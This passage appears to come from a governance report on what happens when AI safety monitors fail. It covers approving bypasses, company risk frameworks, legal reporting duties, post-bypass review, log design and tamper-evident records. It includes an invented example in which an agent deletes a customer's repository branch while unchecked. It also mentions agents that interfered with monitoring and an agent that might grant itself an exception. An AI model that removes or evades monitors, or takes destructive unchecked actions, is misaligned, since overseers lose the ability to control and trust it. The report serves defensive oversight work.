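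An agent can still help the approver by gathering logs or estimating the repair time. But if it writes the request, picks the evidence and recommends an answer, the approver may simply click to accept without checking anything. At least one piece of evidence should come from a source other than the agent. For example, the approver can send a test request through the substitute filter, which takes about a minute.

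A fail-open setting is consistent with this rule because a person chose it in advance and the software can't widen it. An agent that weighs up the situation and grants itself an exception is making a new decision.

### What the companies' own frameworks provide

The largest AI developers publish frameworks for severe risks. These mostly concern whether to train or launch a model, so they give only indirect guidance on a filter that fails after launch.

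OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. The board can reverse that decision.

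The safety group advises and executives who also answer for revenue decide, which is close to the opposite of what a bypass needs. That arrangement is normal corporate practice for a launch that takes months to prepare, and the board has time to step in. During an outage, the board would probably hear about the decision after service was restored. OpenAI describes its board committee's role as oversight. It wrote in November 2026 that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations about safeguards, which leaves open how often it does.

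The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protection. This has some logic, since withholding a dangerous answer prevents less harm if anyone can get it from another company's model. But it would be a bad reason for a bypass, because nobody can establish during an outage what a rival's model would have answered, and an approver under pressure would be inclined to assume that it would have given the dangerous answer.

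The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. Under the newer framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further measures reduce that risk enough. It has no specific rule for a monitor that fails after launch.

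OpenAI does commit to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. The loss of a biological weapons classifier is foreseeable. If OpenAI listed it there, along with the required response, staff wouldn't have to work out during the outage whether the original approval still applied. Any other operator could do the same in a page or two.

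OpenAI does sometimes pause. It stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 to bring safeguards up to standard, it said at the time, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Those pauses followed incidents and worrying test results, and they reflect the discretion of the company's leaders more than a binding rule. The rules may also change soon, since OpenAI announced in August that it was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

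Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July. Version 2 gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on safeguards. In February, version 3.0 dropped the company's promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That change concerns the development of new models and probably doesn't permit running a deployed model without its classifiers, but it does make a pause less certain than before.

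The current policy also has Anthropic write periodic Risk Reports and provides for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. These reports would be a sensible place to publish the total time each important monitor was down. An outsider could learn little from a single two-hour gap, but 40 of them in six months would suggest that the classifier is unreliable.

Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in version 3.1 (17 April 2026). In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the update an improvement overall but calls that section thin, and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. In its own summary, *Frontier safety*, the company promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". If frontierrisk is right, a Google engineer with a broken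 filter would learn little from the framework about who may keep the service running and who can overrule that person.

### Telling staff and customers

An approved bypass is dangerous to anyone who still believes the monitor works. Human reviewers need to know that fewer cases will reach them, and support staff need to know why a complaint about a harmful answer is now urgent. Engineers on neighbouring systems need to know so that they don't take the monitor's substitute offline for maintenance.

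The operator should quickly tell business customers who build on the service about the bypass, since they may want to close their own product or add a check. A school and a software company will react differently to the same fault, and only they know which functions matter. The operator can tell them privately, because a public notice that the filter is down would also inform the people it normally blocks. Some secrecy is therefore reasonable during the bypass. Once the monitor is back, that reason no longer applies, and the operator should tell anyone whom an unscreened answer or action may have harmed.

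Companies tend to plan for incidents more thoroughly than for faults. OpenAI's framework describes an incident response plan in which staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, set its severity, inform the right internal teams, and then check whether the law requires an outside report. If a monitor fails with no known harm, staff could decide that no incident has occurred yet and skip the remaining steps. The operator can prevent this by treating every bypass as an incident from the start, even if most turn out to be minor.

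### When the law requires notice

Whether a regulator has to hear about a failed monitor depends mostly on whether the law in question is concerned with risk or with harm. The main laws specific to advanced AI had these starting dates and deadlines as of late November 2026:

| Law | Applies from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Immediately or without undue delay for a risk; 2 to 15 days for a serious incident |
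| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

The EU AI Act has the strictest rules. They apply to high-risk systems, which include many AI tools used in recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and medical devices. General chatbots are usually not included. Article 20 covers the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform the organisations that use it. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must inform the authorities,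 even if nobody has been harmed.

Under Article 26, a deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use if it has reason to think that normal use may present such a risk. A hospital therefore could not lawfully approve a bypass once it had concluded that the missing monitor put patients at risk. It could argue that a substitute safeguard had removed the risk, so it has a strong reason to test that substitute beforehand.

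These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply first to listed uses such as recruitment, and later to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, concerns the same systems, so it presumably has little practical effect until then. It requires a report only when there is harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

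For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A filter crash that harms nobody is generally not a serious incident. The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, adds a duty that comes closer to covering such a crash. OpenAI's framework reflects this duty. It commits the company to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". An eleven-month gap in a biological weapons classifier on a public service would probably meet that test even if nobody had exploited the gap, but a two-hour outage with a good substitute would hardly do so.

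California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the term's four definitions require actual harm, which can be death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from losing control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An ordinary monitor crash meets none of these definitions. An agent that removes a monitor because it misread an instruction might not meet them either, since it acted by mistake and didn't use deception.

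The same law can penalise a bypass without requiring the company to report it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises continuous screening for biological weapons in its framework would break that promise by approving a bypass of that screening. The penalties give the frameworks some force, but they also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, which may partly explain why the frameworks cover failed monitors so thinly.

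New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a reportable safety incident if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That would have required developers to report some monitor failures before anyone was hurt. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's and appear to have removed this trigger while keeping the shorter deadline. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date. Developers covered by Illinois' SB 315 need to check its trigger and starting date separately, since neither follows from the other states' laws.

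An operator can face legal action even if it had no duty to notify anyone. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which can apply whether or not an AI statute required a report. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure about weakened monitoring and asks a judge to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged practices, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

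No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The word "knowingly" matters here because a bypass is always a knowing decision, whereas a silent failure may be negligent. A plaintiff who finds the approval will not have to prove what the operator knew. Keeping no record would still be a mistake, though some lawyers may think it safer, because an operator with no evidence of its reasons would have a much weaker defence.

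Companies have good reason to tell regulators more than the law requires, at least when a bypass runs past its limit or involves a monitor that guards against severe harm. When nuclear plants report outages that last too long, the regulator can notice a pattern across plants. Reporting every brief fault would make the useful cases hard to find, and companies will hesitate to volunteer information that a prosecutor could use. They would probably report more if the law guaranteed that such reports couldn't be the sole basis for a penalty.

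### The review afterwards

Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may" conduct a retrospective "if needed" after investigating an incident. A review should be compulsory after every bypass, because an operator that reviews only the ones that went wrong will learn little about its usual practice.

The reviewers should not include the person who asked for the bypass, the person who approved it or anyone who reports to either. They should check whether the conditions held throughout, what the substitute missed and whether the approver knew enough to decide. They should also review some of the requests the approver refused, because an approver who refuses everything also does harm, and incident reports won't show it.

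Colleagues from another department can review a mild case, and they understand the system. For a monitor against severe harm, at least one reviewer should come from outside the company. OpenAI's new assessors are the most developed example of outside access, although their work so far covers training and internal use, not outages of public services. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

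The terms given to OpenAI's outside assessors show how hard it is to be independent inside another company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. One assessor, Apollo, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

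The missing messages would seriously hamper anyone reviewing a bypass. The formal approval gives the official reason, but the engineers' chat from that night may include a message saying that the substitute filter wasn't working. Investigators learned a good deal about Boeing's decision from similar internal correspondence.

Reviewers may also face limits on what they can publish. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's announcement that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. This last provision is worth copying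 because it doesn't expose the employee who spoke but still shows readers where the company refused to help.

The review also needs deadlines. Screening the stored traffic from a four-hour bypass may take 16 hours, so a first report within three working days is realistic, and 30 days should be enough for the final one. If the reviewers miss a deadline, the operator should suspend permission to bypass that monitor again. Without such a consequence, reviewers will usually put other work first.

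Finally, the reviewers need the power to end the practice, because the product team could ignore a recommendation. They should be able to delete a pre-approved bypass from the operator's list, or require a better substitute before anyone uses the bypass again. Three bypasses of the same monitor in 90 days could automatically suspend the permission until the reviewers have looked at all three together. The product team could appeal to the board's safety committee, but the permission should stay suspended during the appeal, and the committee should have to give written reasons for restoring it.

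## What the record of a bypass must contain

The bypass record documents one bypass from detection to final review. Reviewers who look into an outage a week later depend on what was recorded at the time. Software must log the details of each request, since nobody can write down 20,000 an hour. The people who kept the service running must write down their reasons, which the logs don't capture.

### What software logs for every request

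The log needs nine fields, recorded continuously. An operator that starts logging only when a monitor fails will have no record of the minutes before anyone noticed the failure.

| Field | What a reviewer can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Time, from one shared clock | When the gap began and ended |
| Route to the model | Whether the gap affected one product or all of them |
| Request and account numbers | Who sent unscreened requests, and whom to warn |
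| Model version that answered | Whether the model had changed, and whether earlier tests still apply |
| Monitor version and settings | Which monitor judged the request, and how strictly |
| Verdict: passed, flagged, blocked or not screened | How much traffic nobody checked |
| Reason for a missing verdict | Whether the monitor timed out, gave an unreadable reply or never ran |
| What the service did | Whether it served, held or refused the request |
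| Number of the bypass, if any | Whether anyone had approved serving the request unscreened |

Many services already keep part of this record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the usual contents of AI logs as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. An operator could have all of these and still be unable to tell whether a filter ran on a given request.

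Software other than the monitor should write these entries, because they are most useful when the monitor is not running. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one flag disabled both the classifiers and their logging. A log written by the software that passes requests to the model would have recorded 133 million exchanges with no classifier verdict.

A separate count can reveal traffic that skipped the log as well. If the inference engine produced 480,000 answers in a day and the log has 452,000 entries, 28,000 requests took an unlogged route, like the file routes on the AISIX gateway.

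### Why "no flag" must not become "passed"

A monitor produces no flag when it finds nothing wrong, and also when it never runs. Software that stores both cases as "passed" treats a check that never happened as evidence of safety.

It is easy to mistake an invalid classifier reply for approval. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California, San Diego, includes a short sample program that sends a request to a safety classifier. The classifier should return 1 for a violation and 0 for none. The program blocks the request if the value is 1 and prints "Allowed" for any other value, so an empty value, a 2 or a 1 stored as text would all count as approval. The guide tells developers to check the format and decide how to handle missing or invalid replies. The sample omits this for brevity, but people copy samples. A safer program would accept only 0 as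 "passed" and record anything unexpected as "not screened".

Recording unscreened requests as passed also distorts statistics. Suppose a service receives 480,000 requests a day and its filter normally blocks 0.1% of them. If the filter is down for four hours, it misses 80,000 requests and blocks about 400 of the rest. Counting the unscreened requests as passed lowers the block rate to 0.083%, which could be mistaken for a slight improvement in users' behavior. Leaving them out keeps the rate at 0.1%, and the 80,000 appear on a separate line, where somebody will ask about them. Engineers may also use old logs to train the next classifier, which would then learn from harmful requests labelled as harmless.

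The simplest protection is for the software to record "not screened" before it calls the monitor, and to add a verdict only when a valid one arrives. If the system crashes in between, the entry is still correct.

When a request is screened late, the operator should record the result as a new entry with its own time and leave the original entry unchanged, because a request that passed the next morning was still unscreened when the user read the answer. If a monitor turns out to have approved everything for a month, the operator should likewise keep the old verdicts and add a note that they are unreliable, so that reviewers can see what staff believed at the time.

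### One bypass from failure to closure

In this invented example, a company runs coding agents and uses a classifier to check their actions for destructive mistakes. About 2,000 actions an hour need a verdict. If the classifier times out, the service lets the action through, but once 200 have gone unchecked, it refuses every action that needs a verdict. The company uses the approval limits suggested earlier for accidents by agents, which are two hours for the safety officer on duty and eight for the head of safety, both counted from the failure.

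| Entry | The record | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Action classifier, version 14 | Which approval limits applied |
| Failure | 3 March, 02:10: first timeout. An update at 02:05 had cut the classifier's memory | When exposure began, and whether a change caused it |
| Discovery | 02:16: the software reached 200 unchecked actions, alerted the engineer on call and began refusing. 02:19: the engineer acknowledged | How long the fault went unnoticed |
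| Affected traffic | 02:10 to 02:16: 200 actions with no check. 02:44 to 05:50: 6,200 actions with only the substitute. 31 customers | How large the gap was, and whether the figures match the software's log |
| Reason for not staying stopped | Agents had half moved the code repositories of two customers, whose developers needed them by 06:00 | Whether stopping would have done real harm, and to whom |
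| Compensating safeguards | Version 13 of the classifier; no deployments to live systems | What did the failed monitor's job |
| Proof that they work | 02:38: version 13 blocked 52 of 60 harmful test actions on the live route. All eight misses were deployments. 02:41: the software refused a test deployment | Whether anyone checked before approval |
| Approver | 02:43: M. Osei, safety officer on duty | Whether the approver had the authority and was independent |
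| Start and expiry | Started 02:44, expires 04:10 | Whether the bypass stayed within its limit |
| Extension | 04:04: J. Lindqvist, head of safety, until 06:10. Evidence: the 02:38 test | Whether anyone looked at new evidence |
| Repair test | 05:20 to 05:47: version 14 checked 900 live actions alongside version 13 without a timeout, and gave its old verdicts on 300 stored harmful actions | Whether the monitor was fit to return |
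| End | 05:50: version 14 took over | Total exposure: 3 hours 12 minutes |
| Delayed screening | 09:30: version 14 checked all 6,400 actions and flagged 27. A person read them and found 26 harmless. At 02:13 an agent had deleted a branch of a customer's repository | What got through |
| People told | 02:50: all 31 customers. 10:15: the customer with the deleted branch, who restored it from a backup | Whether those affected could act |
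| Review findings | 6 March, first report; 26 March, final report. The bypass was wider than its reason, and the extension had no new evidence | Whether the company can use the bypass again, and with what changes |
| Closure | 26 March: reviewers limited future bypasses to named customers and required a new test for each extension. The service now refuses deletions at the first timeout | Who has to change what |

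The only known harm, a deleted branch, happened at 02:13, half an hour before anyone approved a bypass. A record that began with the approval would have shown three uneventful hours and left out the deletion. The most important fault was the setting that let 200 actions through.

The engineer named two customers in the reason for the bypass, but the bypass covered 31, so the reviewers could see that it was too wide. They could not have made that comparison if the engineer had written "customer impact" as the reason. The extension had a similar weakness, because the head of safety signed it on evidence that was 86 minutes old.

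Delayed screening found one deleted branch, but it may have missed other harmful actions. Version 14 misses some even when it is working normally, so the record should give the result as "one found".

People who have to fill in 16 entries at 02:40 may write something careless or leave it all until morning. Software can supply the times, the versions and the traffic counts. Before the bypass starts, people need to provide only the reason, the compensating safeguards, proof that those safeguards work, the approver and the expiry. The software should block the bypass if any of these is missing. The other entries can wait until the monitor is back.

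### What the law requires

No law discussed here requires a record like this one. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest, but they mostly cover the part of the record that the software produces.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to identifying situations where the system may present a risk or has substantially changed, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article prescribes specific fields only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

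The article doesn't mention filters or classifiers. A safety monitor's failure is plausibly an event relevant to identifying a risk, so a provider whose log can't record that failure would be in a weak position, but no court has settled this.

The law also requires providers to keep automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months (Article 19). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

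These duties take effect alongside the other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set those dates, also exempts high-risk systems already in service by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore run an older recruitment tool for years without any duty to keep these logs.

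The same regulation lets the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems, order an operator it supervises to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary. An operator therefore needs a way to suspend automatic deletion at short notice.

It is debatable whether Article 12 covers the human half of the record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. If regulators adopt that view, the approval of a bypass would belong in the log. But Article 12 requires automatic recording, so a form filled in the next morning would not satisfy it. An operator can prepare for that interpretation by having the approval software record each decision as it happens.

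### What NIST recommends

The most useful official guidance on overrides is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to MSSP Alert's *NIST Widens Security Privacy Framework Beyond Federal Government*, the law requires US federal agencies to follow it, except those concerned with national security. It is a recommendation for private companies unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

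The audited override control, AC-3(10), applies to systems that decide who may use what. It allows people to override the automatic decision only under conditions and in roles that the organisation has defined, and it requires the system to generate audit records. These three requirements also fit the bypass of an AI filter well, although a filter isn't an access control in this sense.

NIST says an override may be necessary, for example, when there is a threat to human life or an event that threatens the organisation's ability to carry out critical functions. The threat to life matches the exception already suggested for emergency bypasses. The threat to critical functions is too broad for an AI company, because almost any long outage of its main product would qualify.

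NIST's control AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve certain actions. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when protecting public safety requires an immediate response. A bypass record that names both approvers lets reviewers notice if the same two people approve every bypass.

### Private content and how long to keep it

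Triton AI's guide advises developers to log the classifier's decision without the sensitive input. This is good advice for the everyday log, but an operator needs the input to screen a request later. The operator can keep the nine fields in a log that contains no request text, and keep the text of unscreened requests in a separate encrypted store that only the screening software and a few reviewers can open.

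The log is sensitive even without conversation text, because an entry that links an account to a self-harm flag reveals something about a person's health. Entries should therefore use account numbers that only a few staff can match to names. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that logs need different protections against leaks than the model or its document search does. A company can tightly control what its chatbot reveals and still let every engineer read the conversations in a log.

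Some customers pay for a service that stores none of their content. The operator can't screen that content later, so it should not count delayed screening among the safeguards for their traffic. If the bypass depends on delayed screening, the operator should keep the service down for those customers or ask whether they would accept temporary storage.

How long to keep each part depends on how late someone might need it:

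- The text of unscreened requests can go once delayed screening and the review are complete, perhaps after 30 days.
- The log without text should last longer than the legal six months. A six-month log would have covered little more than half of Anthropic's eleven-month gap. Two years seems reasonable.
- The bypass record should last at least five years, which is how long the AI Office has to act on an infringement by an operator it supervises. It contains little private information if its authors refer to requests by number.

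Silent failures are the hard case because the operator doesn't know to keep the text. Storing every conversation for years would create a larger privacy risk than most filters prevent. For a monitor that guards against catastrophic misuse, longer storage may be worth that risk. For other monitors, frequent test requests are better because they shorten the period anyone would need to search.

### Protecting the record from changes

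The people who run a service can often edit its logs, and after a bad bypass some of them have a reason to. Natanzi and Tang list insiders with privileged access to logs and deployment settings among the threats to language-model systems, and give defences that include separation of duties, approval workflows and control of cryptographic keys.

Separation of duties means that neither the engineer who requests a bypass nor the person who approves it can alter the record afterwards. They can correct a mistake by adding a dated entry, with the original entry still visible. No AI agent should be able to change or delete entries either, since agents at OpenAI have already interfered with monitoring.

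A hash chain makes changes to the log detectable. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes at all. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous one:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.

An insider who can rewrite the whole log could hide a change by recomputing every later hash. To prevent this, the software can send the latest hash once a minute to a system that another team or an outside company controls. The insider then has less than a minute to make an undetectable change. The hashes contain no private text, so sharing them reveals little private information.

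A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was never written. To detect that, the operator needs the separate count from the inference engine, controlled by different staff. The chain also can't verify that an entry is true. If the approver records a test that never took place, the chain will preserve the false entry, although the log should contain no test requests from that time.

### Exceptions too common to review

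Complete records are of little use if there are too many for anyone to read. Hospitals ran into this problem with emergency access to patient files. Their systems normally let staff open only the files their role requires, but because care is unpredictable, staff can override the restriction by giving a reason.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on access overrides. Staff used them so often and widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. Checking the logs for misuse was infeasible, partly because they were huge and partly because many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list.

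*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* also supports this point. It simulated a fictional hospital system and concluded that a large hospital could not audit all its overrides, and that auditing even a few per cent would be a very large job. The simulation is weaker evidence than real logs and does not replicate the 2006 study, which covered a single hospital and is now 20 years old.

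The comparison with hospitals fits best where users or support staff can dismiss a filter's verdict on individual requests, because overrides soon become about as frequent as in a hospital. At 200 overrides a day and five minutes each, reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours of work a day. A company that bypasses a monitor 12 times a year can review every case.

A random sample of overrides can miss every improper one. If ten of 1,000 overrides are improper and reviewers read a random 5%, they have only a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten. They would do better to read every override that involves severe harm and sample the rest.

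Preset reasons such as "urgent" take no thought to select and give reviewers nothing to check. They are still useful for counting bypasses by category, so the form should ask for both a category from a short list and a sentence with a specific detail, such as the name of the customer whose work is half finished. Software can flag a sentence that the same person has pasted into 30 records.

Rostad and Edsberg also used the informative reasons as starting points for working out how staff could get the access they needed without an override. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, accepts that clinicians must be able to bypass controls in an emergency, and recommends fitting the controls to the way care works. An AI operator whose psychiatric customers override the self-harm filter 50 times a day should likewise change the filter's rule for clinical notes,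 so that the remaining overrides are few enough to read.

### When logging is down too

A bypass can cause logging to fail by filling the disk, because the operator has to store everything it didn't screen and agents produce a lot of text. If each of 20,000 requests an hour comes with five megabytes of history, the store grows by 100 gigabytes an hour, and a disk with 300 gigabytes free will be full in three hours.

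NIST's control AU-5 covers logging failures, including full storage. In the version reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, the organisation must alert named people within a set time and then take any further actions it has specified. Under a stricter version, the system shuts down. Tenable's *AU 5(4)*, which has an older text of that stricter version, notes that an organisation may consider a full shutdown too drastic and choose a partial shutdown or a mode with fewer functions.

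That flexibility makes sense when only logging has failed, because the monitor is still blocking harmful requests and the operator loses only an hour or two of evidence. If the monitor is down as well, the operator can't count the unscreened requests, screen them later, identify the people it should warn, or show that the substitute ran and the compensating safeguards worked.

If a monitor and its log fail together, the operator should stop the service at least until someone has found the cause, even when the monitor is a minor one, such as an insult filter in an office assistant. Turning away thousands of people to protect a record may seem excessive in that case, since the missing log barely makes the assistant's answers more dangerous. But the two failures most likely share a cause, and staff don't yet know what else it has disabled. An attacker who wanted to hide would also target the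 log first.

A backup log makes this rule less burdensome. Open Security Architecture's *AU-15 Alternate Audit Logging Capability* explains that a backup may record only part of what the main log records, because it is a short-term measure. For a bypass, the backup needs to record the time, the route, the account, the verdict or "not screened", and the text of each unscreened request. Each server can write these to its own disk, so the backup doesn't depend on the network or the central store. If a test entry shows that the backup works, the operator can consider a bypass under the usual conditions.

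Without any log, a bypass is defensible only under the 30-minute emergency exception, and only when a life is at risk and there is no other way to help. During that time, the service should be open only to the people who need it, and someone should keep a list of requests by hand. A hospital ward that makes 40 requests in 30 minutes can write down each one and save the answers, but a public service that receives 10,000 can't, so it should stay closed.
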